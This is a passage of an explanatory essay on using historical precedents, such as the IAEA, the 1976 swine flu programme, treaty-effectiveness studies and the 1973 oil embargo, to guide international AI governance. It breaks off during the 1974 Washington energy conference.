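# Historical precedents for coordinating the governance of transformative technologies

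## What is a governance precedent, and why do people look for one for AI?

A governance precedent is a past attempt to control a technology or resource, used as a guide to a current decision. The most common precedent in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023), US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, and it dates from 1957. Its inspectors visit power plants and research reactors in countries without nuclear weapons to check that nobody moves nuclear material into military use. This accounting and inspection work is called safeguards.

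In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a similar body. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than people. The new authority would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether companies met safety standards and restrict what they released. The power to restrict releases goes well beyond the IAEA's role. The IAEA counts and inspects nuclear material, but it has no say over which reactors a country may switch on.

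UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea three weeks later, as Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) reported. On 18 July he addressed the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. According to the UN text of that speech, he named three possible models for a new UN body: the IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common rules for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Altman repeated the call for an IAEA-like body at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*.

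Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, has changed the model he cites for AI governance. He once cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a guide when an interviewer asked about the comparison with Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the atomic bomb. This account is second-hand, from *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary that criticizes the nuclear comparison. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) instead, which Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes as the industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under government oversight.

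Hassabis's proposal changed along with the precedent he based it on. He now wants the United States to start alone, with a body funded mostly by the AI companies. At first, the companies would volunteer their best systems for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a system would have to pass them before its maker could offer it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies, and Hassabis hopes it would lead to international standards. In the same essay, he compares human-level AI to the discovery of electricity or fire, which conveys its scale but doesn't provide an institution to copy.

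### The terms

In a historical comparison, the *source case* is a past episode whose outcome is known, and the *target case* is the present problem to which someone wants to apply its lesson. In 2023, Altman used nuclear inspection as the source case and superintelligence as the target case. A source case is a *precedent* when someone uses it to guide a present decision.

A *transformative technology* is one that changes economies or the balance of power on a large scale. People have said this of oil-based industry and nuclear fission, and now say it of AI. Oil is a resource, not a technology, but states that depended on it had to solve many of the same problems together.

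A *regime* is the set of rules, bodies and habits by which states jointly govern a subject. The IAEA is only one part of the nuclear regime. Rosenthal and Stern (2019), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, list many others, including conditions on exports, US protection for allies who might otherwise want their own bomb, sanctions, and treaties that keep whole regions free of nuclear weapons. An "IAEA for AI" would likewise be only one part of a regime, and calls for one leave open who would do the rest.

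The IAEA is unrelated to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded in 1974.

### Why states find it hard to act together

States often fail to cooperate even when all of them would gain from it. The simplest reason is *free riding*, which means benefiting from others' restraint or spending without contributing. Suppose that a country loses 3 units by giving up a harmful activity, but that doing so brings each of ten countries, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten give it up, each ends 7 units ahead. But a country that carries on while the other nine stop ends 9 ahead. Carrying on leaves a country 2 units better off whatever the others do, and if every government reasons this way, all ten gain nothing. The nuclear trade has a version of this problem. A supplier that sells without conditions can win customers from stricter ones and still benefit, like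 everyone else, from the safety their restraint provides.

Fear that a rival will cheat is a separate difficulty. A government may be willing to keep an agreement but hold back because it can't be sure that the others are keeping it. This fear is sometimes justified. Libya, for example, pursued a nuclear weapon in breach of its treaty obligations before giving up the programme in 2004. Scharre (2018), also excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, argues that treaties deter little by themselves, and that countries show restraint when they expect retaliation in kind. Germany and Britain did not use poison gas on each other in the Second World War, though both could have. If Scharre is right, a state needs a way to detect a breach before it can respond. *Verification* is the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

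A limit that looks even-handed on paper can also burden one state far more than another. In 1946 the United States, the only country with an atomic bomb, offered through the Baruch Plan to place atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that it did so because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, as Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Better inspection would not have resolved this dispute, which was about the terms themselves.

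### Forecast, design and warning

People who cite a precedent may want any of three things from it, and they seldom state which.

Some people want a precedent as a *forecast* of whether states will cooperate on AI. In September 2025 Guterres told the Security Council that the world had met such challenges before, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety" (UN News, 2025). Hassabis had drawn a gloomier lesson from climate change that April. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, an interview with Perrigo (2025), he doubted that countries would act together quickly enough to matter.

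The history of nuclear weapons is a reason to be cautious about forecasts. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973. His list included Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, none of which built one. As of 2023 only nine states had nuclear weapons, and only three of those had acquired them after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the United States and the Soviet Union expected many more nuclear states and quietly worked together to limit their number. McNamara's forecast probably helped to bring about the treaty that made it look mistaken. Anyone who uses the small number of nuclear states to predict restraint over AI is also predicting a similar effort to achieve it.

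Others look for a precedent to help them design a body that states should build. The literature review *International AI Institutions* shows how common this use is. It sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, from panels that establish scientific consensus to agencies that enforce restrictions, and counts 35 existing institutions that authors commonly cite as examples. In 2018, for instance, France and Canada set out to create an intergovernmental panel on AI modeled on the IPCC.

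An institution's design can look easier to copy than it is, because the conditions that made it work aren't visible in its formal structure. Roberts, whom the review cites, points out that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before the IPCC. AI had nothing comparable in 2018. The review itself also warns about decades-old models, because states now tend to stretch existing rules and bodies to cover new problems, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Even so, the UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Guterres described in November 2026 as a way to give all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

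Proposals that failed can also serve as precedents. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that some authors cite the proposals of 1946 to show how far governments were once willing to go. Those proposals would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activity. Nobody carried them out, but they were official policy for a time, so writers who want equally drastic measures for AI can point to them.

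The remaining use of a precedent is as a *warning* about what can go wrong. Ord (2022), one of the works in Hatz's review, looked at how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Ord concluded that an AI developer shouldn't rely on a secret lead to leave time for safety work just before it builds a very powerful system, because even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, the key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.

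Hatz argues that a precedent used as a warning doesn't have to resemble AI as closely as one used as a blueprint, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This seems right, though a warning still requires some resemblance. Ord's advice, for example, holds only if AI secrets leak about as readily as atomic secrets did, and nuclear history can't establish whether they do.

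The distinction matters in the debate over the IAEA. If computer chips are harder to control than uranium, the agency is a weaker design to copy for AI, but that has little bearing on what nuclear history might teach about secrecy or about offers that one side finds unfair.

### AI in late 2026

A few private companies build *frontier AI*, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Training and running these systems takes enormous amounts of computing power, or *compute*. In a 2025 interview with Hassabis, Perrigo noted that only a few technology giants had the infrastructure to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the mental abilities of a person. Models that anyone may download are some way behind the frontier, though Hassabis called them "pretty good" and included those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

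The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them and depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Nvidia dominates chip design. AI Frontiers, which described this supply chain in June 2025, also cited reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicted that Chinese firms would eventually catch up.

China and the United States are the main rivals. Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, have both argued for limits on the sale of advanced chips, partly to keep a strategic advantage and partly to gain time for safety work, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. Both also want international cooperation on safety standards. The US government opposes formal structures for governing AI worldwide but may support voluntary cooperation, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India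 AI Impact Summit* (2026).

The technology is also moving fast. In April 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was perhaps five to ten years away, but by July 2026 he thought it was "probably only a few short years". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that on 23 November 2026 Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

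This haste largely explains why people look for precedents. International control of AI has almost no record of its own to learn from, and governments may have only a few years, so they can't count on learning by trial and error. Older technologies have longer records, and the table lists the main episodes in chronological order.

| Date | Subject | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Nuclear | The United States presents the Baruch Plan to the United Nations |
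| 1957 | Nuclear | Governments found the IAEA |
| 1968 | Nuclear | States sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970 |
| 1973 | Oil | Arab producers impose an embargo on the United States and other countries |
| 1974 | Oil | Importing countries found the IEA |
| 1975 | Genetic engineering | Biologists meet at Asilomar, California, to discuss limits on gene-splicing experiments |
| 1979 | Oil | Revolution in Iran disrupts supplies again |
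| 1987 | Ozone | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals |
| 1987 | Nuclear | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the INF Treaty on missiles, with inspections |
| 1993 | Encryption | The US government proposes the Clipper chip, which would let officials unlock coded calls |
| 2023 | AI | The UN Security Council holds its first debate on AI |
| September 2026 | AI | Technology executives sign a voluntary agreement with President Trump |
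| November 2026 | AI | Guterres asks for a multilateral framework within a year |

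## How can a sound historical comparison be told from a misleading one?

One episode in history is a good guide to another only if the resemblances between them had something to do with the outcome. A long list of resemblances can't show this, because any two episodes are alike in some ways and different in others.

### Which likenesses count

An argument from analogy starts from known similarities between a source case and a target case, then concludes that the target probably shares a further feature of the source. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed setting out such arguments in two columns, one for each case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*. Reading across the columns shows where the cases match, and reading down a column shows how the features of one case are related, especially which caused which.

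The entries fall into three groups, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. The *positive analogy* consists of the known similarities and the *negative analogy* of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of facts about the source case that nobody has yet established or ruled out for the target. The argument's conclusion always starts in this third group, because if it were already settled, nobody would need the argument.

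An extra similarity can weaken a comparison, although textbooks often advise counting similarities and treating more as better. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they also live on Mars, which is frozen too. But cold hinders life, so this similarity weakens the argument. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica but more likely to have microbes than it is today.

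Hesse required a causal link between the known similarities and the feature that the argument infers. In 2010, the philosopher Paul Bartha stated the requirement more broadly, with two conditions. The similarities must be clearly connected to the outcome in the source case, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case. A single difference that breaks this connection can defeat the argument, even if many similarities remain.

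English courts reason in a similar way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. It did so because the manufacturer could have foreseen the harm and the woman had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But another court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A lift is much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but that likeness had no bearing on the reason for liability.

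Bartha's version allows for connections other than proven causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link. But he could also propose an experiment to test his guess. Governments can rarely test a treaty before adopting it, so they have more reason to insist on knowing the cause.

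The same reasoning applies to proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear safeguards work because inspectors can measure nuclear material, so the argument depends on whether AI offers anything comparable to measure, which is an open question. The similarity people often mention first, that both technologies have civilian and military uses, doesn't answer it.

A sound comparison also needs an accurate account of the historical case, because a supposed difference between two cases can disappear when the older one is examined closely. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreements about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. States settled it through long political and technical negotiation. Röhrlich makes this point when discussing the common claim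 that nuclear technology has a hard line between these uses while AI has none.

None of this amounts to a formula, and the philosopher John Norton argues that there can't be one, because each analogy depends on particular facts about its two cases. As a rule of thumb, a more modest conclusion can rest on a weaker comparison. Many analogies are meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation, and a precedent too weak to support a forecast about AI may be strong enough for that.

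### A method for officials

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a course at Harvard on the use of history in government, set out their method in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They designed it for busy officials to use with a pencil. Officials first sort what people say about the present problem into what is known, what is unclear and what is merely presumed. Then they list the similarities and differences between the present problem and every past case that comes to mind, before anyone uses that case to argue for a policy.

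Neustadt and May advised officials to follow the comparison by studying the history of the problem itself. They recommended asking "what's the story?" before asking what the problem is, and drawing a timeline back to the story's beginning. Officials who do this often find that the present dispute has a longer and less familiar history than the favoured precedent suggests.

Finally, Neustadt and May suggested testing presumptions by asking people what odds they would give on them, because experts who all call something "possible" may have very different probabilities in mind. They also proposed asking what new facts would change a person's mind, which they called "Alexander's question" after a doctor who asked it during the swine flu affair of 1976.

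In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong showed what happens when a government compares cases without this discipline. He studied the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large ground forces to the South. Using declassified records and interviews, he showed that officials relied on historical comparisons in private to define the problem and to judge the stakes and likely results of each option. This challenged the view of some historians that leaders cite the past mainly to sell decisions they have already made.

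The Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, persuaded American officials that giving way in Vietnam would bring a larger war. The Korean War had more influence on how they responded. The United States had kept a non-communist South Korea independent by defending it against the communist North, which suggested that intervention could work. But China had entered that war when American troops advanced far into the North. Khong argues that the memory of China's entry helps to explain why President Lyndon Johnson's government chose gradual bombing and a ground war confined to South Vietnam over harsher options.

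In October 1964 George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, listed differences between Korea and Vietnam in a long memo. South Korea had had a stable government, and the United States had fought there under a United Nations mandate. The Korean War had also begun with an army crossing a border, while South Vietnam faced an insurgency within its own territory. This last difference bears directly on why the earlier intervention succeeded, since driving back an invading army is a different task from defeating guerrillas. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better precedent, but his colleagues weren't persuaded. Drawing on psychology, Khong concluded that people tend to pick precedents by surface resemblance and then discount evidence that doesn't fit them. If so, listing differences is more useful before officials settle on a precedent than afterwards.

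### The swine flu programme of 1976

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) begins with a respiratory illness that spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, in January 1976. One recruit died in early February. Laboratories found that some of the sick had a virus like one that circulated in pigs, and scientists linked that pig virus to the influenza of 1918, which had killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests later showed that the virus had passed from person to person among more than 200 recruits, according to Sencer and Millar in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*.

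David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, convened an advisory committee on 10 March. Three days later he finished a memo that recommended vaccinating the whole population, at a cost of $134 million. Officials relied more on the comparison with 1918 as the proposal moved up through the government. The Secretary of Health, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. That figure was the 1918 toll, doubled because the population had roughly doubled. The committee's members had privately put the chance of an epidemic at between 2% and 20%, but the White House never saw those estimates. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March.

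The table sorts what people knew that month in Hesse's way.

| Point of comparison | 1918 | Fort Dix, early 1976 | Status in March 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of virus | Related to a pig virus | Related to the same pig virus | Known likeness |
| Passed between people | Yes | Yes, on one base | Known likeness |
| Treatment for pneumonia after flu | No antibiotics | Antibiotics | Known difference |
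| Time to make a vaccine in advance | None | Several months | Known difference |
| Severity | About half a million US deaths | One death | Open |
| Spread through the general population | Worldwide | None detected | Open |

How deadly the virus was and how easily it spread were the two most important questions, and its resemblance to an earlier virus did little to answer them. There was even some evidence against easy spread. Doctors had documented two human infections with swine influenza in the United States in 1974 and 1975, and Sencer and Millar report that neither had spread beyond family members who had been in contact with pigs. At Fort Dix, unlike in those cases, the virus had clearly spread between people, but barracks full of new recruits in a cold winter are an unusually good place for that to happen.

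Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher, made a second historical argument for the same conclusion in the *New York Times* on 13 February. He observed that flu had swept the world in 1946, 1957 and 1968, at eleven-year intervals, and urged the country to prepare for the next pandemic, but three dates are very little evidence for a cycle.

The choice of source case greatly changed the expected number of deaths. The committee's lowest estimate was a 2% chance of an epidemic. If the epidemic resembled that of 1918, scaled up to a million deaths, the expected loss was 20,000 lives. If it resembled the 1957 pandemic, which killed about 70,000 Americans by the usual estimate of the time, the expected loss was 1,400. Either figure might justify making a vaccine, but the higher one gave a stronger reason to inject everyone at once. Nothing found at Fort Dix showed that 1918 was the better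 guide to severity.

Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, suggested a middle course of making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg found that Alexander had spoken so mildly that some colleagues only vaguely remembered the suggestion. Alexander also asked what information might change the group's mind about vaccinating everyone, but nobody answered. If the committee had agreed on an answer, it would have had a reason to stop later. The southern hemisphere's winter passed without a swine flu epidemic, and the programme went ahead.

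Vaccination began on 1 October, after a dispute over who would pay for any injuries and after one manufacturer had made vaccine against the wrong strain. Within two weeks, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections. Nobody showed that the vaccine had killed them, but several states temporarily suspended their programmes. Doctors then reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials halted the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Researchers later estimated that it had caused roughly one additional case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The Fort Dix virus never caused an outbreak anywhere else. According to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*, the affair set off a lasting public backlash against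 flu vaccination.

Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar, who helped run the programme, later defended the decision, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They have a point, because a decision can be reasonable and still turn out badly, and a stored vaccine might have reached people too late, since flu travels fast and immunity takes about two weeks to develop. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006) describes how heavily the memory of 1918 weighed on officials who had little time and poor information. But their defence justifies only caution in general, and doesn't show that 1918 was the right precedent or that the government was right to make one decision in March and never revisit it.

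### The cases that nobody remembers

People remembered 1918 because it was a catastrophe. Outbreaks that died out were much less memorable, although they were just as relevant to what might happen after Fort Dix. This is a form of *selection bias*, the error of drawing a lesson only from cases that people noticed because they succeeded or were dramatic.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave the standard treatment of the problem in a 1990 article, *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. In one example, scholars had studied a few fast-growing countries, such as South Korea and Taiwan, and noticed that their governments had repressed trade unions. Some concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes looked at a much larger set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, the relationship largely disappeared, because many governments had repressed unions in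 countries that grew little.

The same error can affect claims about how international agreements come about. Suppose a historian studies eight treaties on dangerous technologies and finds that every one followed a crisis. This doesn't show that a crisis usually leads to a treaty, because the historian looked only at cases that ended in one. To test that claim, the historian needs to start again from the dangerous technologies, of which there are 100 in this invented example.

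| | Treaty | No treaty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| No crisis | 0 | 20 | 20 |

All eight treaties followed a crisis, but only 8 of the 80 crises (10%) led to a treaty, so waiting for a crisis would usually not have produced an agreement.

These figures don't even show that a crisis helps. Suppose that crises make no difference and every technology has a 10% chance of a treaty. The chance that none of the 20 technologies without a crisis would get one is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the pattern could easily arise by luck. Because crises were common in this imaginary world, most treaties would have followed one even if crises made no difference. To learn whether crises matter, the historian would have to compare how often treaties appear with and without a crisis, using many more cases.

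Selection also affects compliance rates. Researchers have often found that states keep most of the treaties they join. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the treaties cause this compliance, since governments may sign mainly what they already intend to do. Such a treaty "screens" states, separating the willing from the unwilling without changing how either behaves. In reply, Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted this problem but disputed von Stein's statistical method and argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A high compliance rate is therefore not enough to tell how much a treaty changed states' behavior.

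### What happened across many treaties

One remedy for selection bias is to collect every study that meets a fixed standard, whatever its result. Steven Hoffman and colleagues did this for treaties in a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They kept 224 studies that measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries.

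The studies measured very different things, from child labour to trade flows, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate. They then pooled the results for six fields. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties showed consistent evidence of their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not.

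Poirier and Hoffman compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance and found that only enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. They also report that treaties negotiated by more countries tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because each additional government asks for something weaker, though they call this pattern only suggestive. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from the date of signing than from the date a treaty took legal force.

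If these patterns carried over to AI, an international inspectorate that could report violations but not penalize them would be a poor design, and a small group of states might do better than the whole United Nations. There are good reasons to treat both conclusions as tentative.

The most serious difficulty in comparing treaties is that they don't all address equally hard problems. Mitchell argues in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that a fair comparison has to allow for these differences. A treaty that asks states to give up something they can easily replace may look better designed than one that asks them to give up a fuel their economies run on. Trade agreements have a similar advantage, because members can punish a cheat by withdrawing benefits from it. Human rights treaties are harder to enforce this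 way, because a government that mistreats its own citizens takes nothing directly from its treaty partners, and they have less to withhold.

Selection may also explain some of the worst results. The review associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Political scientists had seen this pattern in human rights treaties before. According to Washington Monthly, Yonatan Lupu argued that it probably reflects which states choose to sign rather than the treaties' effects. Selection could also affect the finding on enforcement, since governments willing to accept penalties may be the ones that already intend to comply.

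Z-statistics also have a drawback, because they show how clearly an effect stands out from chance but not how large it is. A small effect in a big study can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small one. The lack of a measurable effect in a field also doesn't necessarily mean that its treaties failed. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied some treaties rigorously enough to tell. A treaty that almost every state has joined is especially hard to study this way because there are few non-members for comparison.

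Other researchers have looked for the conditions under which agreements work, rather than for an average effect. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, reviewed 147 articles from 20 years of one journal and identified several conditions for success, including the use of tools other than formal rules. This approach can reveal successes that an average would hide, but it depends more on the reviewers' judgment. The Hoffman review is best used as a caution against assuming that a treaty outside trade and finance worked just because governments signed it.

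### Why not give up on comparisons?

The historian Adam Tooze is among those who distrust historical comparison, which can go wrong in many ways. But avoiding it altogether may not be safer, because officials who never discuss a precedent may still be relying on one. In 1976 the memory of the 1918 flu influenced people who had never compared the two outbreaks point by point. Khong found that officials also used historical comparisons in private discussions, where they had no public to persuade. Hatz argues that researchers should keep examining the analogy between AI and nuclear technology because policymakers already use it. Reasoning from general principles also relies on history, since most of what anyone believes about how states behave comes from watching what states have done.

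There's less evidence that deliberately using history improves decisions. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by the research organization RAND and the Long Run Institute. In June 2024 they brought 12 people, including business leaders and two former members of Congress, to Washington for a day. The participants imagined a world in 2045 in which people were flourishing with the help of AI, and worked backwards to the policies that might have led there. To inform their discussion, they had three case studies from the 19th and early 20th centuries, one on machines that displaced workers, one on technologies such as electricity, and one on monopolies.

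The organizers thought the history had widened the participants' imagination and kept it realistic. But they hadn't designed the workshop to test this, and Lempert and colleagues recommend that future workshops be designed to test it. Most participants also had earlier ties to one of the two organizations. So the main evidence for examining precedents is the known failures of unexamined ones.

### Six tests for a precedent

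Adding up how many of these tests a comparison passes would repeat the mistake of counting similarities. The importance of each test depends on what the precedent is used for. The fifth matters most for a forecast, because a forecast is a claim about how often something happens. The third and fourth matter most for designing an institution. A comparison used as a warning can fail several tests and still be sound, as long as it passes the first.

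1. Is the same cause at work? A person using a precedent should be able to say what produced the outcome in the source case and point to the same thing in the target case. In 1976 officials could point to a related virus, but not to whatever had made the virus of 1918 so deadly.

2. Are the payoffs similar? The parties should stand to gain and lose in much the same way from keeping the agreement, breaking it or staying outside. A lesson from trade treaties may not hold where the members have no benefits to withdraw from a cheat.

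3. Is the speed similar? An institution has to be able to form and act before the thing it governs has changed. Röhrlich notes that states took more than a decade after the Second World War to build the first international nuclear authority. On AI, Guterres has asked them for a framework within a year.

4. Can outsiders observe what the agreement limits? If inspectors could count or measure the controlled item in the source case, there should be something in the target case that they can count or measure too.

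5. Do the failures count as well as the successes? The comparison should take in cases that began in the same way and ended differently, including those in which nothing happened.

6. Does the lesson survive a second source case? The second case should share the supposed cause and differ in other respects. Officials who set the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 beside that of 1918 would have seen that a new flu virus could sweep the world and kill far fewer people.

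## How did oil-importing countries coordinate after the 1973 embargo?

In October 1973 Arab exporters stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands. Thirteen months later, sixteen importing countries signed a binding agreement to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a crisis. It was unusually exact, with a formula for working out which member owed oil to which.

### Why importers were exposed

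Before the 1970s, a small group of American and British companies controlled most of the world's petroleum. They kept prices low and steady and decided how much to produce in each country, as Colgan (2021) explains in *Partial Hegemony*. Five exporting governments founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960, but the companies continued to set the official price for another decade.

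Importers could also draw on spare production capacity in Texas. Since the 1930s a state body, the Texas Railroad Commission, had held wells below full capacity to prevent overproduction, so the United States could pump more in an emergency. When Arab exporters tried an embargo during the Six-Day War of 1967, it failed because of this spare capacity and a well-supplied market. But world oil consumption more than doubled between 1960 and 1972, and in 1971 the commission allowed producers to pump all they could. By 1973 the United States was importing more than a third of its oil, and spare capacity in the world market was down to about 1%, as Yergin recounts in *The 1973 Oil Crisis* (2023). The market could no longer absorb an embargo like the one that had failed in 1967.

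Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Ten days later OPEC raised the price of oil by 70%. The next day the Arab exporters responded to American support for Israel with a plan to cut production by 5% a month and sell no oil to the United States or the Netherlands. In December OPEC set the official price at $11.65 a barrel, up from about $3 at the start of October.

Oil supply fell much less than the rise in price suggests. William Simon, who ran the US Federal Energy Office, estimated that production outside the communist countries fell by just under 10%, from 47.8 million barrels a day in September to 43.2 million in November (Federal Reserve, *Washington Energy Conference* papers, 1974). By January it had recovered to 46.2 million. Yergin puts the net loss at 9% of total supply, or 14% of the oil traded between countries, but nobody knew this at the time. Buyers with poor information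 bid for any cargo they could find, and in November some paid more than $15 a barrel for oil that had sold on the open market for $2.12 in September.

OPEC's revenues rose from $23 billion in 1972 to $140 billion in 1977 (Atkinson 2024, *OPEC and the post-war evolution of the oil industry, part 2*). Colgan calls the change that began in 1973 the largest peaceful transfer of wealth across borders in history.

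### Every government for itself

Governments first looked after themselves. The Netherlands asked its partners in the European Community for help, but they wouldn't openly share oil because they feared that the Arab exporters would punish them too. France and Britain, which the exporters treated as friendly, had the most to lose if they were seen helping.

International oil companies, rather than governments, spread the shortage among importing countries. Oil from one country can usually replace oil from another, so a company could send Arab oil to countries that the exporters still supplied and divert Iranian or Nigerian oil to the United States and the Netherlands. This made the embargo on particular countries much weaker than it looked. The production cuts did the real damage, because rerouting could not make up for lost output. The companies' approach annoyed France, which thought its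 pro-Arab policies entitled it to better treatment, according to the magazine VQR.

Relying on the oil companies again would have been risky. They could move oil around because they controlled so much of it, but exporting governments were now taking over both prices and oilfields. Importing governments also knew little about what the companies were doing. Simon complained that these governments lacked adequate data even on the supply arrangements between importers and exporters.

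Meanwhile, governments pursued private deals with exporters. Such a deal could make sense for the country that signed it, but it left less oil for other importers and encouraged them to offer more. Simon warned that these deals would eventually hurt every buyer. The United States didn't follow this advice for long. Auffant (2022), in *Globalizing Oil, Unleashing Capital*, describes a scramble for oil and dollars in which France acted independently and the United States soon joined in through a financial partnership with Saudi Arabia. Auffant also traces the Iranian and Iraqi nuclear programmes to the oil shock, so the rivalry among importers also made nuclear technology harder to control internationally.

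Importers could free ride on each other's cuts in oil consumption, just as they could when buying oil. Simon estimated that non-communist countries would consume 46.4 million barrels a day in 1974 if oil cost $8.50 a barrel, and 50.3 million if it cost $4.50. To hold the price at $8.50, exporters would have to leave wells idle. If Saudi Arabia did this alone, it would produce at only 44% of its potential. The less importers consumed, the more income some exporter would have to give up to keep the price high. But any fall in the price would benefit every importer, including those that had cut nothing, so even countries that agreed on what they wanted had an incentive to free ride.

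### The Washington conference

On 9 January 1974, President Richard Nixon wrote to the leaders of the main oil-importing countries. He wanted them to meet in Washington the next month to develop a common programme, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Thirteen countries, including nine members of the European Community, sent ministers to the conference, which opened on 11 February.

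Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, told the ministers that the world had to cooperate or face economic collapse, and he wanted importers to present a united front. Michel Jobert, the French foreign minister, replied that France could not follow the American formula, according to UPI's *Oil-consuming nations disagree on best solution to fuel crunch* (1974). At his closing press conference two days later, Jobert also doubted that the proposed measures would do much good, according to CVCE's *Press conference given by Michel Jobert* (1974).

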